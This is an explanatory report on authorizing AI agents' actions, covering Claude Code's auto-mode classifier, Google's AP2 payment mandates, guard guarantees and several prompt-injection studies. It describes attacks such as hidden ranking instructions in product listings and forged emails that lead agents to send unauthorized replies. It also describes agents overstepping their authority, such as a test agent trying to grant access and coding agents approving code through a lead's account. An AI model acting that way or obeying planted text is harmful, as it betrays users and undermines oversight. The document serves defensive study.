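| Accept edits | It edits files in the working folder freely and asks about most other things |
| Plan | It explores and writes a plan, and normally can't edit the source code until the user approves it |
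| Auto | A second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place |
| Don't ask | The software refuses anything that would otherwise need a prompt |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything runs at once, with no safety checks |

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most of its subscription plans. Interactive terminal sessions on every plan now start in auto mode, with a few exceptions such as organizations that use the settings for US health-privacy law.

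In auto mode, the software first applies the user's rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. Some routine actions, such as reading files in the project, then go ahead without review, and most others go to the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. The first is fast, outputs only yes or no, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material more carefully and makes the final decision.

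When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's own explanations. Text on an attacker's web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and a deceived agent's explanations can't influence its decision. But the classifier also can't trace where a value came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's number in a list or made it up.

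According to Anthropic's documentation, a user who approves a force-push in conversation must name the specific branch. Saying only "You can force-push" doesn't clear a block on overwriting a shared code history. The approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing one. A prohibition such as "don't push" lasts until she lifts it, but the classifier rereads it from the conversation each time, so it can be lost if the software shortens a long conversation. For a firm guarantee, she needs a written deny rule, which doesn't depend on a model's memory or judgment.

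### How often the classifier is wrong

The engineers who built auto mode published three error rates for an early version, in which the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as the classifier:

| Test cases | Number | Kind of error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Blocking a harmless action | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Allowing a dangerous action | 17% |
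| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Allowing a dangerous action | 5.7% |

The middle figure is based on only 52 cases, so its true value could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic calls it "the honest number" because those cases came from real work. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has asked for changes to a pull request (a proposed code change) but has not agreed to a force-push.

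In the later experiment, the paid testers and the classifier judged the same 1,053 commands. The classifier blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would therefore have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943, while interrupting people about a thousand times. But these commands were clearly dangerous, and the testers knew nothing about them that the classifier didn't. The experiment measured how well each notices danger, but a person helps most by knowing things the classifier doesn't.

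Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different work.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded when the latest models ran without the extra safeguards, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. The attacks had also been prepared against an older model and didn't adapt to the new ones, a weakness that Nasr and colleagues had exposed in earlier tests. Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation. Crosley recounts in *Claude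 Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an outside researcher reported successful attacks on auto mode later that month, in small samples.

Anthropic doesn't claim that the classifier makes an agent safe. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### An independent test with ambiguous requests

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) cites a much worse figure for Claude Code, a false-negative rate of 81.0%. The figure comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation of auto mode, which studied what happens when the user's goal is clear but the limits of her permission aren't.

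Their benchmark has 128 prompts about the maintenance of software systems. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes how they built it. There are four tasks: cleaning up branches of code, canceling jobs, restarting services and deleting leftover files. Each task varies in how precisely the user names the target (four levels), how much the action could affect (four levels), and how risky the environment is (two levels), which gives

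$$4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 2 = 128.$$

Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on these tasks in auto mode and took 253 actions that changed something. A Claude Opus model, with human verification, judged whether the user had authorized each one. By that standard 142 were unauthorized, and auto mode let 115 of them through:

$$\frac{115}{142} = 81.0\%.$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from 73.8% to 87.4%. Auto mode also blocked 22 of the 111 authorized actions, about 20%.

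Part of the problem was that 36.8% of the 253 actions were of a kind that auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. The classifier couldn't stop actions it never checked, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation would predict. But it also missed 70.3% of the unauthorized actions among the 160 it did review.

Ji and colleagues deliberately chose borderline cases, so the 81.0% doesn't estimate how often an ordinary session goes wrong. They attribute the gap between their figure and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload. The ambiguity lay in the user's own requests, so the figure doesn't measure resistance to attackers either. Tallam uses it to argue that defenses focused on hostile content are insufficient, but it is better evidence of how hard it is to infer consent. Anthropic has changed the classifier and its rules since the April 2026 test.

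It would be useful to know how well people judge the same cases. The user might well do better than the classifier on these, because she knows which branches she meant to delete. A classifier can detect that a command erases a disk at least as well as a tired programmer can, but it can only guess what she intended. This suggests asking for approval only when a request is unclear, or when an action is serious and the person knows something relevant about it, and letting software handle the rest. However, Ji and colleagues' results suggest that the classifier is not yet very good at identifying unclear requests.

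### What an approval should cover

A sound approval records who gave it and the exact action it allows, including the arguments. It expires, it can be used only once, and the person gives it through a channel the agent can't operate.

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, by the product leader Vivek Vuppala, gives the example of Emily, who has a customer review the next day. She asks her company's assistant for permission to view a dashboard of the customer Acme's usage. Neither her login nor her request establishes what the assistant may do in response.

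The assistant finds the dashboard in a catalog that lists only what Emily may discover, and asks her to choose if two match. Software checks that she is assigned to Acme and may request viewing access. The assistant then shows her exactly what it will submit, and when she confirms, the system records roughly this:

```
agent     = company assistant
for       = Emily's account
action    = submit one request for viewing access
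resource  = Acme usage dashboard
expires   = if not used in time
uses      = 1
```

The request system compares the submission with this record and accepts it once. If the reply gets lost and the assistant submits the same request again, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. If the assistant asks for editing access or another dashboard, Emily has to confirm again.

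Her confirmation covers only the request. She knows what she needs but has no authority to open the dashboard, so a designated approver has to decide. In the meantime she mentions that the owner is away and asks the assistant to just give her access. The assistant tries, and the application refuses, because the assistant's connection can check permissions but can't change them. (One of Vuppala's own test agents had attempted this without any attacker involved.)

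When the approver agrees, a separate service reads the account, dashboard and access level from the stored record and ignores any assistant output about them. It also checks that Emily still works on the Acme account and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard. It sends the application a request to grant access only if both checks pass. A manipulated assistant could still have led Emily to request the wrong dashboard, but it couldn't turn the approval into a different permission.

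All of this depends on a person having actually confirmed the request. Vuppala thinks a signed-in session may be enough for routine requests, but for risky ones he recommends a confirmation the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey or a biometric check.

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines code approvals at the author's financial startup, Bashi AI, which required each change to its main code to be approved by someone other than the person who wrote it. For 71 of the 263 changes merged under this rule, the only valid approval was one that a coding agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. GitHub, the service that hosts the code, recorded each of these as an ordinary approval by the lead. He may have decided some of them himself and told the agent to submit them, but it is impossible to tell from the records. When an agent can use a reviewer's account, the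 reviewer's name on an approval is weak evidence that the reviewer made the decision.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Shopping tests these ideas well because a purchase involves several companies that don't trust each other's agents. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) so that a shop and a payment company can verify that a customer authorized what her agent is buying. Its current specification is *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*. Two groups at FIDO, the industry alliance behind passkeys, are continuing work on a standard.

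AP2 relies on mandates, digitally signed statements of what the customer has authorized. When she is present, a purchase works like this:

1. The shopping agent finds a product and assembles an order. The merchant signs the resulting checkout, which lists such things as the items and the price, and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent prepares two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers the purchase and the Payment Mandate covers the payment for it. Both contain a hash of the merchant's checkout, a short code that changes if anyone alters the checkout.
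3. A "trusted surface" displays the purchase and the payment to the customer. If she approves, it returns the signed mandates to the agent.
4. The company that holds her payment details verifies the Payment Mandate and releases a credential for this payment.
5. The merchant verifies the Checkout Mandate and completes the sale.

The trusted surface must not use a language model, and every check must run in ordinary code. The specification treats an agent as a potential attacker, so it doesn't rely on the agent to report honestly what the customer approved. If $H$ is the hash function and $h$ is the value in the signed mandate, the merchant accepts only if the signature is valid and

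$$H(\text{checkout}) = h.$$

Suppose the customer approved one pair of shoes for $95. If the agent later changes the order to two pairs, the hash no longer matches and the merchant must refuse. A valid signature is therefore good evidence that she, or someone who controls her signing credential, approved this checkout, but it is no evidence that the shoes suit her or that the agent had good reasons to recommend them. The specification doesn't cover how the agent decides what to buy.

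### When the customer is away

Some purchases can't wait for the customer to approve them. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* gives the examples of buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale and buying a jacket once its price drops below a limit.

For these, the customer signs "open" mandates in advance. They contain constraints on the purchase instead of a finished checkout, along with the agent's public key. When the agent has found something suitable, it signs the finished, or "closed", mandates itself with the matching private key. The verifiers check the customer's signature on the open mandates, the agent's signature on the closed ones, and the constraints. If the constraints are $c_1, \dots, c_n$, the purchase must satisfy

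$$c_1 \wedge c_2 \wedge \dots \wedge c_n.$$

| | Customer present | Customer away |
|---|---|---|
| What she approves | One finished checkout | Limits on a future checkout |
| Who signs the finished mandates | The customer | The agent |
| What the checks establish | She approved this purchase | The purchase is within her limits |
| When she can notice a bad choice | Before she pays | Usually after the sale |

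Each constraint needs a defined check that ordinary code can run. A limit of $120 is easy to check, but "good for outdoor use" isn't, unless somebody first turns it into a list of acceptable products. The merchant's code can therefore enforce the customer's budget, but the agent has to judge whether a product meets most of her other preferences.

The open mandates should expire as soon as the task allows. The agent must not present them for another purchase until it has received a rejection of the previous one, so that one permission isn't used to pay for several orders. This rule relies on the shopping agent to follow it, and that agent is the only participant that AP2 expects to run on a language model. A payment company that wants to be sure the rule is followed should probably keep its own record of the mandates it has already honored.

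### The "Whispers of Wealth" tests

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested whether an attacker can influence a purchase before anyone signs. They built a shopping system with AP2's earlier design, in which the customer is present and approves three mandates: one each for her intent, the cart and the payment. All four agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. In every trial the customer wanted basketball shoes for outdoor use.

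In the main attack, a dishonest merchant hides instructions in a product description to make the agent rank that product first. The product came first in all ten trials with the hidden instructions and in none of the ten trials without them. In six of the attacked trials, the ranking clearly contradicted what the customer had asked for. In the other four, the product partly fit her request, so it was harder to say how much the attack had changed.

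In the second attack, which did not involve signatures, a dishonest user tried to get the system to reveal other customers' data and succeeded in two of ten trials. In one typical failure, the system accepted the user's claim to be someone else without verifying it again. Version 0.2 requires checks to run in ordinary code, which should prevent this if developers apply the rule to the customer's identity.

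These results come from a small number of trials of a single task on an old model. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of around 70%, and newer models resist injections better. Debi and colleagues measured the ranking of products, not completed purchases. A customer who saw the wrong shoes on the approval screen could have refused them, at least in the six obvious cases.

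The study is more persuasive about the order of events than about how often the attack succeeds. The agent chooses the product before anyone signs, so no signature can protect that choice. Suppose the planted text makes the agent recommend a mediocre $95 shoe over a better one. The merchant signs an accurate checkout, and the trusted surface correctly displays the shoe, size and price. The customer approves, assuming the agent compared the alternatives fairly. All the hashes match and the signatures are genuine. If she had instead signed a $120 limit in advance, the purchase would pass the same checks without anyone looking at the shoe.

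AP2 is meant to provide evidence for disputes, since its mandates and receipts show what the customer approved and what the merchant sold. Its developers don't appear to have replied to the study, but they could fairly answer that they never promised the agent would shop well. If the customer complains about the shoes, the evidence will show that she authorized the purchase. The merchant's hidden instructions would normally be in neither the checkout nor the payment record, so someone would have to look for them in whatever the agent kept of its search.

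## What can authorization guarantee when the agent's observations are false?

Authorization schemes can keep an agent within its limits even if everything it has read is false, but a deceived agent can still do the wrong thing within those limits. For example, a signed mandate can hold a shopping agent to a budget while the agent picks the wrong shoe.

### The guarantee and its proof

Suppose the online shop's support agent may refund up to $50 per call, and only to the account that paid for the order. A guard outside the model checks each refund against this rule and the shop's order records.

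Let $e_1, \dots, e_n$ be the agent's effects on the outside world, in order. Let $P$ be the policy, $F_i$ the facts that the guard consults for the $i$th decision, and $S(P, F_i)$ the set of effects that the policy permits given those facts. Then

$$e_i \in S(P, F_i) \quad \text{for every } i,$$

provided that four assumptions hold:

1. Every external effect passes the enforcement point.
2. The attacker can't alter the policy.
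3. The attacker can't alter the facts that the guard consults.
4. The guard's software applies the policy correctly.

The first assumption means that every effect must pass the guard, and the other three mean that the guard lets through only effects in the permitted set. Every effect is therefore in the permitted set, whatever the model believes. An email can convince the agent that the customer has changed banks, or that the shop's owner is demanding an exception, but any refund will still go to the account that paid.

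Kairos, the guard around a virtual machine, gives a guarantee of this kind even against a fully hostile agent. Hempel and colleagues assume that the machine is sealed and the software is correct. Because the agent constantly sends text to the company that runs the model, they must also assume that this company is not working with the attacker.

Releasing only the right effects is a separate goal, which also requires assuming that a deceived agent doesn't disguise values to hide where they came from. Guaranteeing that no effect bypasses the guard is much easier, but that guarantee is only as useful as the permitted set is narrow, since it would hold even under a policy that permits everything and protects nobody.

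### When an assumption fails

Each of the four assumptions can fail in an ordinary deployment.

| Assumption | How it could fail at the shop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every effect passes the guard | The agent also has a browser that is logged in to the payment company's website | It makes the refund there, and the guard never receives a call |
| The attacker can't alter the policy | The $50 limit is in a settings file that the agent can edit | A planted instruction raises the limit first |
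| The attacker can't alter the facts | The agent has a tool for correcting order records, including the paying account | The guard compares the attacker's account with itself and allows the refund |
| The software is correct | A comparison mishandles an odd value | A forbidden refund passes |

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, notes that a rule in the prompt fails the second assumption because untrusted data in the same input can override the rule. The paper adds that the check must move outside the model, but that this is not enough, because a second model used as the guard still receives text that the agent controls.

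The third assumption matters most when observations are false, because the guard relies on records that can also be false. Suppose an accounts clerk receives a forged letter about a supplier's new bank and updates the vendor database. The guard will then reliably approve payments to the thief and refuse payments to the supplier. The guarantee therefore holds even when the model is given false information, but only if the company's records are correct.

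It can also be hard to tell which records an outsider can write. Many calendars accept invitations from strangers, even though a user's calendar looks like her own data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives calendars as an example of a source that a system shouldn't treat as trusted. The paper's theorems depend on seven assumptions about the deployment, several of which concern details a developer could easily overlook. One is that a fresh session clears everything the model has retained from untrusted content, and a product that carries memories between conversations violates this assumption. Another is that the attacker can't observe any effect of a refusal, unless the analysis allows for an attacker who can.

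### A proof about leaks

Dongol asks how much an injection adds to what an attacker could learn anyway. He compares the real agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same guard but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker who injects instructions can tell two secrets apart only when some input to the reference agent would also reveal the difference.

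For example, Alice authorizes her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker's email contains the instruction "send your calendar", and the agent obeys. Under Dongol's definition this isn't a leak, because the attacker could have obtained the calendar by requesting a meeting. If the instruction also gets the agent to include a password reset code, that is a leak, because no meeting request would have produced the code. The advantage of this definition is that nobody has to write a separate list of what the agent may disclose.

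Dongol's main result concerns a fence, which takes tools away from the agent when it reads untrusted content. The agent is relatively secure for any plan if, by the first untrusted read, the guard has permanently revoked every tool that an injection could call. The proof covers injections that consist of a single call, a model that obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, and an attacker who sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. Dongol checked it in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each step of a proof.

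It matters when the plan locks a tool. Suppose the agent has to read a stranger's email and a secret, and the plan locks the message-sending tool at some point.

| Order of events | What an injected call could still send |
|---|---|
| Email, secret, lock | The secret, and anything the agent remembered from before |
| Email, lock, secret | Anything the agent remembered from before |
| Lock, email, secret | Nothing |

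Only the last order is safe in general, and it also prevents the agent from replying to the email. That loss doesn't count against the guard under Dongol's definition, because the reference agent runs under the same guard and can't reply either. Even a guard that refuses every call would be relatively secure under this definition. Villa and colleagues therefore define one test for whether a system behaves as expected when nobody attacks it, which a guard that refuses everything would fail, and a separate test for whether it withstands an attacker.

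Human approval can replace the fence only if it is specific. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply, which permits the agent's next message whatever it contains. A planted instruction makes the agent send private data before the reply. The guard lets the data out, then blocks Alice's real reply because the injected message has used up the approval. If she approves the exact content instead, the injected message passes only when it is identical to her reply. Even then, an attacker who measures timing can learn a little, because the reply arrives one step early if the private data happens to match it.

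Relative security can also be too permissive. Suppose a system lets anyone make one guess at a four-digit code and tells them whether it is right, and an injection makes the agent reveal the whole code. An attacker could already distinguish any two codes by guessing one of them, so this is not a new leak under the definition, even though the attacker's chance of learning the code has risen from 1 in 10,000 to certainty.

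The theorem covers only leaks, so it doesn't apply when an agent pays a supplier's money into the wrong account, which reveals no secret. A related paper, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), extends the comparison with a reference agent to whether an agent's actions are correct. In most of the cases it finds insecure, the injection causes a call that the guard allows but the reference agent would never have made.

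### Harm that every rule permits

The support agent may also have permission to close complaints. A seller who works through the shop could reply to a complaint and include a sentence that makes the agent close it. The authorization check allows the call because closing complaints is part of the agent's job, even though this complaint should have stayed open. Requiring the customer's consent before closing any complaint would stop this attack, but it would also leave many finished complaints open.

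Sometimes the agent chooses correctly given what it has been told. A customer writes that a $40 parcel never arrived, and the agent refunds $40, which is under its limit, to the account that paid. If the customer is lying, the shop has lost $40, but a human employee who read the same email would probably have issued the refund too.

The agent's answer to its user can also do harm. Hempel and colleagues exclude harm caused by the text alone, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guide for developers, lists misinformation in a response among the less serious results of an injection. That seems right for a bad restaurant tip but wrong for a false bank account number in a summary, if the user then makes the payment herself.

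The agent's answer can also leak data. If it includes an image from the attacker's server, the user's software may load the image automatically, which sends the attacker any data in the image's address, such as the user's account number. Dongol's assumptions require that the attacker cannot observe any effect of showing the user an answer. A developer can meet this requirement by not loading remote images, but links can leak the same data if the user clicks them.

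### Two hundred refunds

The shop's rule limits each refund to $50 but sets no total. A planted instruction that keeps the agent issuing refunds could therefore cost

$$200 \times \$50 = \$10{,}000$$

without breaking the rule once. The guarantee holds for all 200 calls. It concerns each call separately, as did the rule somebody wrote.

The shop can fix this with a running total. If $a_i$ is the amount of the $i$th refund and $B$ is the daily budget, the guard allows it only if

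$$a_i \le 50 \quad \text{and} \quad a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_i \le B.$$

With $B = \$500$, the guard blocks the eleventh $50 refund, and the most a deceived agent can lose in a day falls from $10,000 to $500. The guard now has to keep a record of earlier calls, because the permitted set depends on them as well as on the current facts.

The total must cover everything that can spend the money. If the shop runs four copies of the agent and each has its own $500 counter, the real limit is $2,000. A counter that restarts with every conversation hardly limits total spending. If two calls arrive at once when only $50 remains, both can pass unless the guard reserves the money for one before it checks the other.

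A budget also lets an attacker block refunds to honest customers. Ten bogus refunds in the morning lose the shop only $500, but they use up the budget, so the agent can't refund anyone else for the rest of the day. The shop could set a separate limit for each customer, but this is weaker against an attacker who can open many accounts.

Privacy loss is harder to total than spending because it has no obvious unit. An agent that reads a person's job title, then her office, then her travel dates may have assembled something she wanted to keep private, although each read was harmless. Surapani and colleagues count this problem among the main unresolved gaps in authorization for agents.

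### Two situations that look the same

An honest customer and a liar can send the same email about the missing parcel. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) prove the consequences of this in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*.

Let $w^+$ be a situation in which an action is right, here because the parcel really is lost. Let $w^-$ be one in which the action is wrong and an attacker has produced the same appearance. Write $O(w)$ for everything the agent can observe in situation $w$, including its memory and the results of any checks, and $\pi(o)$ for the probability that it acts after observing $o$. The theorem states that the chance of carrying out the attack and the chance of blocking the honest request add up to 1. The proof takes three lines:

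1. The situations look identical, so $O(w^+) = O(w^-) = o$.
2. The agent therefore acts with the same probability in both, $p = \pi(o)$.
3. It carries out the attack with probability $p$ and blocks the honest request with probability $1 - p$, and $p + (1 - p) = 1$.

An agent that pays 30% of such claims pays 30% of the liars and turns away 70% of the honest customers. At least one of the two error rates is always 50% or more. A more intelligent agent does no better, because the proof doesn't depend on how the agent decides. A guard with no information beyond $O$ doesn't help either. If it forbids the action, it sets $p$ to zero, which raises the rate of wrongful refusals to 100%.

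The error rates add up to 1, but one kind of error can be more common than the other. Suppose the shop gets 1,000 such claims, and 20 of them are false.

| Share of claims the agent pays | False claims paid | Honest claims refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 980 |
| 50% | 10 | 490 |
| 90% | 18 | 98 |
| 100% | 20 | 0 |

For $40 parcels, the shop should probably pay them all, as many shops do, and lose $800. The theorem describes a limit on accuracy, which a business can accept when false cases are rare and cheap.

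### What removes the limit

The theorem is close to a restatement of what "identical" means, and it applies only if such a pair of situations exists. The attacker must be able to produce the same observation as the legitimate situation, and what the agent has verified must not rule out the attack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they haven't proved that every deployment contains such a pair. They argue informally that pairs will become more common as agents become more autonomous, because attackers can invent any context they like and each method of verification covers only some claims. The "always" in their title therefore rests on this argument about the future.

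If a trusted verifier correctly tells the agent whether the action is appropriate, the two observations differ and the theorem no longer applies. In the parcel example, the shop could look up the courier's delivery record. Real records contain mistakes but still help. Suppose the record shows "not delivered" for 95% of the parcels that really went missing and for 10% of those that arrived. An agent that pays only when the record shows "not delivered" pays 10% of the false claims and refuses 5% of the honest ones. The two error rates now add up to 15% instead of 100%.

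Verification costs something, so the shop has to decide when it is worthwhile. If a share $q$ of claims is false, a wrong payment loses $L$, and a reliable check costs $c$, then checking pays for itself when

$$qL > c.$$

If 2% of claims are false and a check costs \$15, checking saves money only on claims above \$15 / 0.02 = \$750. The expected loss is 80 cents on a \$40 claim and \$80 on a \$4,000 claim. This is a reason to let an agent act alone below some amount, although the share of false claims, $q$, won't stay at 2% once people learn that small claims always succeed. A limit on the running total of unchecked claims caps the shop's losses until it notices the change.

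The check must also test the claim itself. A digital signature can prove that an email came from a supplier's account, but a thief who has taken over that account can send a false invoice with a valid signature.

### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian explain such deceptions with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its context. For example, a doctor may send a patient's test result to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

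Five parameters describe a flow, and the paper applies them to an agent's actions as well. Here they are for an email that asks a company's agent to pay a travel refund and claims that the department head has approved it:

| Parameter | In the travel refund |
|---|---|
| Sender | Whoever wrote the request |
| Receiver | The person who gets the money |
| Subject | The people whose money or data is involved |
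| Information type | A payment, and the details it requires |
| Transmission principle | The condition that makes it acceptable, here the department head's approval |

An attacker gives one of these a false value that, if true, would make the action appropriate. In this email, the attacker has invented the approval. The email may contain no hidden instruction, so a defense that only separates instructions from data has nothing to remove. If the defense makes the agent ignore the whole email, the agent will also ignore genuine approvals.

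An attacker can also manipulate the agent's judgment without changing the parameters, for instance by writing that an important client has been waiting since Monday. Contextual integrity helps sort such cases, but it doesn't settle which norm is correct, and reasonable people may disagree about that.

### How agents judged their own authority

The paper's experiments test whether models can recognize the limits of what a user has permitted. For the first experiment, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause. One claimed that somebody had already authorized the recipient's email assistant to reply, while the other said only that an automated reply would be fine.

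Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, two classifiers that Meta offers for detecting injections, had AUROC scores of 0.43 and 0.59 when distinguishing emails that falsely claimed approval from neutral versions. AUROC is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen email with the false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen neutral one, so guessing would give 0.5. The classifiers weren't built for this task. Another classifier could probably learn to spot claims of approval, but it couldn't tell from the email alone whether a claim was true.

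Training a model to resist injections didn't help either. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 sent an unauthorized reply to 54.0% of the emails with a false claim and to 49.8% of the neutral ones. SecAlign, a version of the same model trained against injections, replied to 88.2% and 85.1%, respectively. The false claim made little difference to either model, and both failed mainly by sending replies that nobody had asked for.

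A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did much better until the attacker could revise the emails. When told only to read or summarize, it wrongly replied to 0.67% of the original emails. Another copy of the model then rewrote the emails, with feedback after each failure, in three independent attempts of up to 15 rounds per scenario. The rewritten emails succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, and the first rewrite was enough in 61.4%.

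In one scenario, a user called Michelle asks for a summary of messages about staff training. The attacker first sends an email claiming that a colleague has cleared her assistant to send confirmations, and the agent warns her that it has received no such permission. The attacker then forges an earlier email from Michelle, in which she mentions that her assistant handles routine acknowledgments. The agent believes the forged quotation and offers to send a reply. A second, vaguer forgery about "standard HR stuff" is less effective, because the agent considers an audit record too formal to fit that description. After a third forgery mentions training confirmations specifically and adds that other departments have already replied, the agent sends the email.

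The best emails also worked on other models without changes, succeeding 63.3% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. The setting favored the attacker in some ways, because he knew the agent's standing instructions, which told it to send appropriate emails without asking the user first. A product that requires confirmation in uncertain cases would have given Michelle a chance to notice that she had never written the quoted email.

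Attacks that used persuasion without forged permission rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They succeeded 79.0% of the time against the older GPT-5.2, but that figure is unreliable because the attacking model sometimes broke its rules and invented an agreement.

Two further experiments involved no attacker. In the first, a user let someone direct the agent in one kind of work, and that person later asked for something outside that work.

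| Model | Out-of-scope requests carried out, no history | After earlier legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

A history of legitimate requests apparently helped the agents work out what the user meant. They carried out in-scope requests more than 90% of the time with or without that history, so they hadn't simply become more reluctant. But an attacker who takes part in the early conversation could shape the history.

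In the second experiment, a colleague's email contained two requests. The user had authorized the first, such as updating an internal tracker, but not the second, which was to email someone outside the company. GPT-5.2 sent the outside email in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. In those cases, the models acted as if permission for the first request covered the second. When the user added that outside communication needed her approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

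In all these tests, the agent had working tools, such as one for sending email, and decided whether to use them. No software outside the model checked the calls. The 96.7% therefore measures how often a model misjudges its authority under pressure, not how often authorization fails. Michelle had asked for a summary, so the developer could have withheld `send_email` for that task, and then no forged quotation could have made the agent send anything. A rule permitting only internal recipients would also have stopped the outside emails from all three models.

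Enforcement would have helped less if Michelle had asked the agent to answer routine messages. The tool would then have been available, and the guard would have needed a way to check whether she wanted this confirmation.

### One problem or two?

Some researchers conclude that defending against injections and authorizing actions are the same problem. Surapani and colleagues treat an injection as untrusted content that gains the user's authority. Whenever an agent calls a tool, they want a guard to check both a record of who gave authority to whom and a record of where the content behind the call came from. An injection succeeds when the first record permits the call and nobody checks the second.

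This is a good way to design a guard, and systems that label data use it, but it leaves out too much to serve as a general account. Someone who falsely claims that a parcel was lost isn't borrowing anyone's authority, because the shop does want its agent to refund lost parcels. An agent also needs limits to prevent it from deleting a database by mistake, even when no stranger's text is involved.

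It seems more useful to treat the two as complements, mainly because they fail differently. A well-trained model resists most attempts, and an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 320 succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{320} \approx 96\%.$$

As long as the policy and the facts stay the same, a guard that refuses a call will refuse it no matter how many times the agent tries. It will also allow a permitted call every time, even if the email that prompted it is highly suspicious.

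| What goes wrong | A model trained to resist injections | A guard outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| A planted instruction leads to a forbidden call | Usually resists | Blocks it |
| A planted instruction leads to a permitted call | Usually resists | Allows it |
| A false fact leads to a permitted call | Helps only if something looks suspicious | Allows it, unless it can check the fact |
| The agent oversteps without an attacker | Doesn't address this directly | Blocks it if the call is forbidden |

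The shop depends on the model to resist a planted instruction to make a permitted call, but it can rely on the guard to block a forbidden call even if the model is poor. The case in the third row requires a trustworthy source for the fact, which neither the model nor the guard provides by itself.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Few developers can write exact rules for everything an agent might do. It is simpler to decide which broad powers the agent shouldn't have at the same time. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the agent fetch private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

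A single tool can give an agent access to private data, expose it to untrusted content, and let it send data out. Willison gives the example of a GitHub tool that could read public issues written by anyone, open private code, and publish pull requests where an attacker could read them. He thinks users who combine tools themselves can stay safe only by avoiding having all three capabilities together, since they can't rely on the makers of the individual tools to notice the combination.

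Meta's Rule of Two generalizes the idea. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change something or communicate externally.

The last property is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as deleting a file. Meta applies the rule to an assistant called Email-Bot, which receives a spam email containing instructions to forward the user's private mail.

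| Properties kept | What the developer restricts | Why the theft fails |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | The bot reads mail only from trusted senders | The planted instruction never reaches the model |
| A and C | The bot has no real private data, as in a test environment | There is nothing valuable to steal |
| A and B | The bot writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | The private mail can't reach the attacker |

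The last row is the obvious choice for an assistant that only summarizes mail, because the assistant has to read strangers' messages in a private inbox but doesn't need to send anything. An assistant that answers strangers from that inbox needs all three powers, so Meta would require a person's approval or another reliable check.

An agent can also change its powers during a session. Meta describes one that browses the internet first, then makes a one-way switch in which it loses the ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems. Dongol's examples show that this is safe only if the agent has no private information in memory when it starts browsing, because an injected call can send that information out before the switch.

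Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objects that untrusted input and the power to change things can be harmful together even without private data. For example, an agent that edits a public website could publish a stranger's lies. Meta presents its rule as a supplement to least privilege and acknowledges that users may confirm warnings blindly. An SC Media article by a Sophos employee describes a practical difficulty. People want agents that read their data, understand outside information and take action, so useful agents tend to need all three powers.

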